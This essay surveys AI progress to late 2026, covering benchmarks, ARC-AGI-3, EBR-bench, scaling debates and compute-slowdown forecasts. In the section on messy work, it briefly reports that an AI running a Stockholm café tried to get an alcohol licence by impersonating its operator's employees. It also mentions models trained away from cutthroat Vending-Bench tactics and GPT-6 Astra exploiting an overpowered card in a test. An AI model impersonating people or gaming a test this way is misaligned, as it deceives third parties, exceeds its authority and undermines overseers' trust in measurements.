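OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In early December, the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, which is a fair guide to how well known it is but not to how hard it is. However, mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, so it is unlikely that the models solved only easy ones.

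Pachocki attributes the change to pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking results began when it switched to a base model with a loss of about 0.76. Zvi accepts this account but thinks pretraining wasn't necessarily the cause, since OpenAI was improving everything else at the same time. A cleaner test, which OpenAI hasn't published, would apply the same RL and the same amount of thinking to an older base model.

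### Shops, vending machines and office work

Progress on messy work is harder to measure. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, is a set of well-specified computer tasks written by experienced people in 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat the human experts on about 40% of them. By July 2026 the graders, now AI systems, preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. Human graders might have been harsher on the model, but less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human answers.

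These are tasks, though, and not whole jobs. Wiblin collected what evidence there was on longer and vaguer work:

- In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. Leading models went from finishing with about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's makers think a good human player could make over $60,000.
- AA-Briefcase gives a model about a month's work in a field such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. Fable 5 led the field but completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.
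- Andon Labs put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband, but sometimes forgot to order food, and it tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating Andon employees. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
- An AI-run shop in San Francisco, also Andon's, went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. The model ran it tolerably from day to day but gave almost no thought to strategy.

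The money lost is weaker evidence than it looks, since most new cafés run by people fail too. The kinds of mistakes are stronger evidence, because few human managers would order 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. Some of the vending-machine scores also understate the models' ability, because labs had trained newer models not to use the cutthroat tactics that win the game.

The latest of these figures are from July 2026, before the newest models. Scores on GDPval and Vending-Bench had risen sharply within a year, but AA-Briefcase and the two businesses were too new to show a trend. Wiblin's impression is that AI has gone from catastrophic failure at messy work to "mere failure". Nobody has a way to measure whether the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work is shrinking. A vending-machine balance and a time horizon have no common unit, so ten times the profit can't be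 compared with eight times the task length.

### Why the choice of measure matters

The same progress can appear to level off or accelerate sharply, depending on the unit used to measure it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) separates measures that have a ceiling, such as a benchmark score out of 100%, from measures that don't, such as time horizon. Loss is also bounded, because it has a floor.

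The two kinds often come from the same underlying ability. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one wrong with probability *ε*, and any error ruins the task. The chance of success is then (1 − *ε*)^*n*, which falls to 50% at a horizon of about 0.69/*ε* steps. The table uses twenty-step tasks, like the hotel booking in Todd's example.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 20-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
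| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 6,931 steps |

Measured by the middle column, progress nearly stopped after the second row, but the last column grows tenfold with each row. Both measures are correct, and which one matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours wants accuracy within those hours and will soon stop noticing improvements, while one who wants to leave an agent alone for as long as possible will notice all of them.

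The distinction also affects who keeps a lead. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any bounded measure, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially, because better chips and shared algorithms bring both close to the maximum score. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat any human champion, even though the best engines are still improving. The gap never closes if progress is measured by time horizon instead.

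Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units like the degrees of a temperature scale, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down depend on the scale. He is right that stretching an axis can turn an acceleration into a straight line. METR's horizon and the ECI both began rising faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the acceleration isn't an artifact of one scale. But the two measures aren't independent, because labs were concentrating on the coding and mathematics skills that raise scores on both.

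### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner published an essay in June 2024 with dated predictions, which are easier to check than most forecasts. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judged in 2026 that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but that most of the political ones had not. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* had reviewed the essay a year earlier. The table lists his main claims and their current status.

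| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GPQA, then at 60%, falls within a generation or two of models | Right. Scores reached 88% with GPT-5 and 94% with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Models learn to use far more thinking time | Right, starting about three months later with o1 |
| AI outpaces many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Right for exams, unclear for jobs |
| AI brings in over $100 billion a year by about 2026 | Right for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, not yet for either alone by August |
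| Power, not chips, limits the build-up | Partly right. Memory and chip packaging were the bottlenecks in 2025 |
| The US government takes over the leading effort by 2027 or 2028 | Little sign of it, and export controls became looser |
| AI can do an AI researcher's whole job by 2027 | Still open |

The list makes his forecasting look a little better than it was, because many specialists already expected several of the things he got right. The prediction about thinking time was the most impressive, since no such product existed at the time.

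*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that follows AI from 2025 through 2027, was more aggressive. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, the scenario's three years would take a little over four and a half, ending in mid-2029. But in November 2026, Zvi wrote that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. That comparison concerns the scenario's most important variable at one company, while the 65% figure averages many measures.

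In autumn 2025, AGI Friday asked whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if he turned out to be right about AGI in 2027 entirely because of unhobbling. The table can't settle this. He had called the lull in larger base models temporary, and GPT-4.5 seemed to be evidence against this, while gains from unhobbling had been larger than expected. The pretraining losses of 2026 have since strengthened his case on base models, but the question is still worth asking because a forecast can come true for reasons other than those given for it.

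### How much of the speed-up came from scaling?

Larger pretraining runs explain little of the faster progress in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the AECI between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. RL and longer thinking explain the speedup better. Labs scaled both enormously, so the speedup counts as a success for scaling if scaling includes every kind of compute.

But part of the speed-up was a one-time gain from raising RL's share of training compute, which was already more than half by October 2026. If that rise had been the only cause, progress should have begun to slow by about then, but METR's data from Anthropic, which run to October, show no sign of slowing.

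Compute per model has grown less than the spending suggests. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them far less. By the estimates Aschenbrenner used, 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 to 12.5 times GPT-4's training compute. He expected the largest run of 2027 to use 100 to 1,000 times as much as GPT-4. The comparison is imperfect because he meant the largest model, and Kaplan's figure may leave out Mythos. Compute for a final training run also excludes the experiments behind it and any larger models that a smaller one can learn from. Still, models that use perhaps ten times GPT-4's compute are doing work that GPT-4 couldn't do.

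*Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving the error rate through pretraining alone takes about 90 times the compute, and that this doubles the time horizon. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Todd estimates, pretraining alone would double the horizon about every 22 months. The horizon actually doubled every seven months, and then every four. The estimate is crude because it assumes that agents never notice and fix their mistakes, whereas RL seems to have taught them to do so. But the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the growth in time horizons came from something other than lower loss.

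The evidence for the past year is more direct. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, and attributes most of it to AI helping with the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers that better methods are adding 2.5 to 3 times as much progress a year as before. Suppose compute and methods had each been adding half an order of magnitude a year, as in Aschenbrenner's count. For the total to double while compute kept its old pace, methods would have to add one and a half orders of magnitude a year, three times as much as before.

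Compute still matters. It kept growing throughout this period, and Pachocki attributes OpenAI's rapid fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. The labs that improved their methods also had more chips for experiments every year. No leading lab has kept its compute constant for even one year since 2024, so nobody has observed how much of the recent pace depends on that growth.

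## Do today's methods lack something that scale cannot supply?

Forecasts based on effective compute assume that enough of it would produce AGI. If today's methods lack an ability that no amount of compute can supply, labs could keep increasing every input and still not reach AGI. Several prominent researchers think such an ability is missing, but they disagree about which one, and models have since gained some of the abilities they named.

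### Better prediction and more ability

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that people were misreading the scaling laws, which predict a model's loss but not whether it will keep gaining abilities. If a model mainly learns tasks that are common in its training text, its loss could keep falling after it stops gaining abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They also thought labs were close to running out of good training text and that the market was pushing them towards smaller models.

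Loss is a poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so a forecast based on loss would have missed the biggest advance of 2024 by predicting too little progress. The lack of a law linking loss to ability doesn't mean that the gains will stop. OpenAI's models began solving famous open problems in 2026, after the loss of its base models had fallen sharply. The preference for smaller models lasted until Anthropic built Mythos, reportedly five times the size of its predecessors.

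The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar objection in March 2022 in "Deep learning is hitting a wall". *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes the article's main passages, which say that predicting words is not deep comprehension and that scaling laws are only observations that might stop holding, like Moore's law. The objection builds on his complaint since the 1990s that neural networks generalise unreliably. For example, someone who understands long multiplication can multiply numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may do well on numbers like those it has seen and fail on longer ones. More training data changes the length at which it fails, but the user still doesn't know what that length is.

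As a forecast, the wall of 2022 was wrong. Marcus's predictions from February 2025 have done better:

- He expected longer reasoning to help mainly in mathematics and coding, where labs can produce large amounts of checked data, and to work badly in the open-ended world. The gains were indeed largest there. But models also improved quickly on GDPval's well-specified office tasks, so the prediction survives mainly for long, messy projects such as those in AA-Briefcase.
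- He told readers to expect a major correction in AI investment, "possibly soon", and thought many AI companies would never earn back their investments. AI shares did fall sharply, about 20 months later. By then the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown about 16-fold since the start of 2025.
- He thought AGI was increasingly unlikely in the near term, which nobody can judge yet.

### Learning about the physical world from text

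Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among those who publicly mocked Marcus's article in 2022. He has since become a leading critic of language models, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that is trying a different approach. He still expects AGI to come from deep learning, but from networks that learn how the physical world behaves and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

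His best argument compares a language model with a child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

through the eyes alone. Thirty trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, come to the same amount. It would take a person about 170,000 years of nonstop reading to get through that text, yet the child understands things about objects and space that LeCun thinks text can't convey. He concludes that models need to learn from video and other sensory data.

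The two totals match, but the bytes are not equally useful. Most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, while people wrote the text to record what they thought was worth knowing. People who have been blind from birth also reason well with far less of this data, though they have touch and can move around.

LeCun's example of something text couldn't teach turned out to be wrong. In a 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

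LeCun has also argued that language models cannot produce long, correct answers because their errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, a 1,000-token answer is right only 37% of the time, and a million-token answer essentially never is. The arithmetic is correct, but the errors turned out to be recoverable. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run each wrote millions of tokens and still produced a proof. His argument still applies to work where nothing reveals a mistake until much later.

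Whether a weak grasp of the physical world would prevent AGI depends partly on the definition. A system could do almost all cognitive work and still be unable to load a dishwasher. It would not be AGI as Hassabis defines it, because he includes physical skill, but it could still count as AGI in the sense most of these forecasts use. LeCun makes the stronger claim that planning and common sense in general depend on understanding the physical world.

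### Learning a new task efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. A lab can improve a system's skill with training data, so exam scores are weak evidence of intelligence, which he measures by how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

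For years, François Chollet's tests were the best evidence that scale was missing something. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Although models grew enormously, the best score rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Chollet concluded that language models were a dead end, and claimed that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

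In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet called this a surprising and important step change, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). By then he had begun work on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which GPT-4.5 scored 0% and o3 scored 1% to 2%. In the talk abstract *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, made the narrower claim that reasoning models could reason well only about subjects their knowledge already covered.

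The third version, released in March 2026, tests this more directly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small turn-based games without explaining the rules, the controls or the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 of them. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains:

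score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)^2, up to a maximum of 1

The score squares the ratio of the person's actions to the system's, so a system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Squaring makes improvement look sudden, because a system that cuts its actions from four times the person's number to the same number goes from 6% to 100%. But it doesn't explain the first scores. The foundation planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as the person, and any level finished within that limit earns at least 4%. Models that averaged under 1% must therefore have failed to finish most levels.

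| 2026 | Model | Score with the standard setup | Score with the developer's memory system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, though many reports used Astra's 99.9% instead. According to El País's *GPT-6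 Astra de OpenAI*, OpenAI had already found that changing two memory settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. So some of the apparent inability to learn was a memory problem that software around the model could largely fix.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. With OpenAI's memory system, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten players. Still, ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could win.

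When researchers also let Astra run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and for predicting patrols. Marcus has long argued that reliable AI needs explicit symbolic rules alongside neural networks, and a model that writes its own solver combines the two. But the network wrote the rules itself, so the result gives labs little reason to look for a different kind of network.

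Before these scores came in, Chollet had said that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He kept to that view after Astra's result. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his AGI forecast forward.

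His view that pretraining alone would not produce this kind of learning has held up. GPT-4.5 scored zero on puzzles that reasoning models later solved, and in the 2026 competition a model with only 76 million parameters scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, far above GPT-4.5. But his stronger claim, that language models were a dead end, now looks wrong.

ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Labs may also have trained their models on many similar games, which would make the test less new to them. The next version of the test, planned for early 2027, will examine whether AI can come up with original ideas.

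### Learning on the job

In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argued that today's models are hard to use for real jobs because they don't improve with practice. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next. No set of instructions would be good enough. A new employee is valuable mostly because of what they learn over months, while a model starts each session with the same parameters and whatever notes someone has given it.

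Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this. A model repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game, and can achieve up to 21 objectives in each game. Epoch chose the game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised, needs little spatial reasoning and rewards long-term strategy and careful play. Epoch gives the model the rulebook, a way to look up cards and a folder for notes, and tells it that only its last few games will count.

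Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that AI models did not improve over as many as 30 games. They stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had achieved. Their main weakness was a penalty called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. The human player took 0.6 points of fatigue a round and lasted about 15 rounds a day, while random play took 3.5 points and lasted about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and lasted fewer than eight rounds, and they didn't get better at avoiding fatigue. They also kept choosing similar decks, even though they could use most of their games to experiment. A guide written by an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

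The finding held for about two months. By the time Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* described the results in autumn 2026, the best models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best one. The human figures come from 13 people who played under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts, but Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen attribute this to its exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players skip much of what the test was meant to measure.

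A model could score high because it was better from the start rather than because it learned from practice. To measure the effect of practice, Epoch also has models play only two games, both scored, and subtracts that result from the result after eight practice games. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three.

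So models can now learn something from experience by writing better notes. It is hard to say how close this brings them to learning like Patel's new employee. Epoch AI dropped its 18-game runs partly because the extra games had little effect, whereas a person in a new job keeps improving for much longer. Outside auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes. The auditors also thought the setup made learning harder than necessary, so the test may understate what models could do with better memory software. The test also covers only one game, in which players can see from their score how well they did.

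Patel had given even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. These results give no reason to expect a later date, and the speed of the change between July and October suggests that AI may reach that level sooner.

### Is research a form of scaling?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours, whereas labs want a model like the student who did almost as well after 100 hours and will have the better career. He expected it to take 5 to 20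 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

Nobody has tested the hundredfold claim, because no lab has increased its training runs that much since he made it. The comparison between students is more favorable to today's models than it may sound. A model that had trained for 10,000 hours on every subject could still do most cognitive work, though it would struggle with a job that nobody had trained it for.

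Many researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in yielding AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The wording leaves open whether RL on new kinds of tasks counts as a current approach. The panel also didn't ask in this question when AGI would come, so someone who expected one more big idea and AGI by 2030 could have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2100. The results predate GPT-5 and almost all the evidence in the table above, so the respondents' views may have changed.

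A more recent view comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 12-person panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. The panel also concluded that scaling was now short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models cost too much. It expects future progress to come more from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

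The last of these is another way of using more compute. The point about cost is also debatable. Anthropic was earning more than it spent on compute when the panel reported, though the panel found no sign yet of AI's benefits in economic statistics. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that labs may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world, but they still consider it possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

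In early 2026, Sam Altman said he would bet that researchers could find a new architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, presents this as an admission that scaling won't reach AGI. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman says that a better architecture probably exists, not that AGI requires one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a roughly 350-fold gain. A similar gain would be worth about 2.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a little over two years of growth in effective compute at Todd's rate. Even someone who thinks the present architecture would eventually reach AGI therefore has a very good reason to look for a better one.

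Much of the argument is about what counts as scaling. Marcus treats reasoning models as evidence against scaling because he uses the term for larger pretraining runs, while people who also include RL and thinking time count the same models as a success. Sutskever's age of research with big computers is hard to distinguish from Todd's expectation that a new driver of progress will appear every year or two.

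If a lab kept today's methods but had a thousand times as much compute for pretraining, RL and reasoning, LeCun would still expect its models to misjudge the physical world, Marcus would expect them to fail unpredictably, and Patel would expect them to learn little from a year in the same job. Someone who believes in scaling would expect most of these problems to go away. The ARC-AGI and EBR-bench results support this view more than they did a year ago, but they come from labs that were improving their methods as well as adding compute, so they don't quite test the effect of compute alone.

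### How long would a new paradigm take?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if the sceptics are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, it could still come soon. LeCun and Marcus usually say that the field went wrong when it turned to language models, so the missing discovery might be about as large as the Transformer, which was nine years old when Alexander wrote. If the problem lies deeper, the discovery might be as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

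He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *t* years will probably last about *t* more. In its simplest form, the chance that the wait ends within the next *s* years is

s / (t + s)

With *t* at nine, the chance reaches 25% after three years, which matches Alexander's figure.

| Size of the missing discovery | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
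| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like the Transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Like modern deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives only the first two columns, which support his conclusion that AGI could arrive by the early 2030s even if the sceptics are right. The third column matters just as much for judging whether a failed build-up would mean a long wait, because the same rule gives a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years.

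Past landmarks can only weakly test a rule this loose. On Alexander's list, the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 comes directly before modern deep learning, which arrived in 2010. In 1976, the rule would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. But it would also have given a 21% chance of a wait at least as long as the actual one, so the late arrival hardly refutes it. In 2014, the rule would have given even odds of the next landmark by 2018, and the Transformer came in 2017.

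The choice of landmarks affects the answer more. Alexander leaves out the LSTM and the 1980s spread of backpropagation, the standard way of training networks. Including them would break up the 43-year gap. ARC Prize considers reasoning systems as big an advance as the invention of language models. If so, the wait for the next such advance began in 2024, and the rule gives even odds that it will come by 2028. Alexander also chose his landmarks with hindsight about which ideas worked, as does anyone who lists breakthroughs.

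Over the next few years, the choice of forecasting method makes less difference. Todd guesses that advances like the Transformer come about once a decade. If they arrive at random, that implies a 26% chance of one within three years and 39% within five. Lindy's law gives 25% and 36%. Alexander adds that the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any science before, which should bring such advances sooner, although that growth is itself one of the one-time gains.

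Both calculations give the chance of some large advance, but AGI may need a particular one. A new architecture that made training a hundred times cheaper would count as a large advance, yet it might not help models learn on the job. AGI may also need more than one advance. At Todd's rate, the chance of at least one within ten years is 63%, but the chance of at least two is 26% and of at least three is 8%. A sceptic therefore has good reason to expect a long wait if they think that models lack physical understanding, reliability and the ability to learn from experience, and that these are separate problems.

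Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but labs spent most of that time scaling up, and large data centres will already exist when the next idea arrives. He thinks that if scaling ever stalls, labs will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume from where it stopped. That is roughly what happened at the end of 2024, when reasoning models took over just as larger pretraining runs seemed to disappoint. Learning on the job would be a harder case, because labs have known for years how valuable it would be and would probably already be using any proposal that worked well.

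## What happens to progress if compute growth slows?

Even if today's methods lack nothing essential, progress depends on how fast labs add compute, and most forecasts expect compute growth to slow after about 2028. No leading lab has been through such a slowdown, so estimates of its effect come from models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, concluded that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, grows in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

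### From compute to time horizon

In their model, a lab spends some of its compute on training and some on experiments that look for better methods. The time horizon depends on effective compute. Measuring all growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year,

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

where k is the number of OOMs by which the horizon lengthens for each OOM of effective compute. Efficiency follows the usual equation for ideas, with experimental compute as the only kind of research effort. When that compute grows steadily, efficiency settles into growing r times as fast, where r is the return to research. If the lab also keeps the split between training and experiments fixed, both grow as fast as its total research compute, and

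growth of time horizon = k × (1 + r) × growth of compute

This gives strict proportionality only if k stays the same as models improve. Whitfill and his coauthors infer that k does because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They estimated the compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

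They put k at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. Multiplying k by 1 + r gives 0.89, so ten times the compute would make the horizon nearly eight times longer. OpenAI's compute and horizon actually grew at almost the same rate, which would make the product about 1. The two figures are reasonably close, given that the estimate of k comes from other companies' models.

But we can't infer from two steady trends that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew exponentially in those years, and a model based on staff numbers might have fitted the record about as well.

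### The check on Llama and Qwen

To test whether k is constant, the team needed models that differ in compute but not in method, so they used two families of downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

They then fitted 30 data points with a single slope, letting each family start from its own level on each benchmark. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest one short of data. When the team instead used the compute that an ideally balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, the R² rose to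 0.949. A curve that bends downward fitted slightly better still, at 0.972.

Training compute seems to lengthen the horizon at a fairly constant rate over about four orders of magnitude. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive because it comes from only two families. The check also covers only half the model, because it doesn't test whether algorithms improve more slowly when labs have less compute for experiments.

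The size of k is also in dispute. If k is 0.454, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the training compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues estimated about 90 times, based on pretraining loss. The forecast uses only the ratio between past growth in the horizon and past growth in compute, not k itself. But if 90 is more accurate, most of the horizon's past growth came from something other than larger training runs, and the forecast holds only if that other source also depends on compute.

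### Later milestones slip furthest

The team projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the rate planned for the final year. In this projection, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It reaches an 80% success rate on them seven years later than the old trend implies.

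The 80% milestone is delayed more because AI is further from it when the slow period begins. If k falls as models grow, as the bent line suggests, the delays get longer, and AI reaches 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

These dates already look too late, because they are extrapolated from a horizon that doubled every seven months. If the 80% horizon, which was three hours in September 2026, keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 167 hours, or one working month, around August 2028. That is before compute growth slows in most forecasts, so the slowdown would delay progress on longer tasks instead.

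### When four months becomes eleven

If compute growth falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, as in Todd's pessimistic case, each order of magnitude of compute will take 2.7 times as long to add. The horizon's doubling time would then rise from four months to about eleven. That is much slower than today, but still about two-thirds of the pace before 2024.

By the same arithmetic, two years' progress would take 5.4 years. Todd's estimate of three to five years is lower because he counts people as well as compute. Whitfill and his coauthors also count both in an appendix, where researchers get about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. With both counted, they find that halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The table applies the appendix's figures to the larger slowdown.

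| What changes | Doubling time | Time for two years' progress | Todd's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 4 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| Compute slows, staff keep growing | 8 months | 4.2 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Compute slows, compute-only model | 11 months | 5.4 years | |
| Compute slows, staff stop growing | 13 months | 6.5 years | 5 to 7 years |

The two calculations agree well, but this is weak confirmation because both start from much the same view of how research works. The second row is more likely at first. Todd thinks the research workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade and will slow in the early 2030s, a few years after compute does.

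### AI that helps with the research

The compute-only model assumes that AI labour doesn't speed up research, and it is explicitly limited to the period before that happens. At Anthropic, it may already have happened. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier rate, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times that rate without AI's help.

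A model in which progress speeds up only when compute does can't easily explain this. It could if Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown unusually fast, since METR's statement is about training. METR also calls the 80% very uncertain. It says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

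The timing of a compute slowdown matters as much as its size. METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident. Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this view. After the report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If he is right, that system will arrive before compute slows, and a forecast that leaves out AI labour will be of little use for the 2030s. But automated researchers also need chips, so slower growth in compute would slow the growth in their number.

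### Growth that wasn't steady

The argument that k is constant relied on steady growth, but the time horizon has grown faster since 2024, doubling every four months. Faster growth in compute explains part of this. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and a horizon growing at that rate would double every six months. Something else must explain the rest of the speedup.

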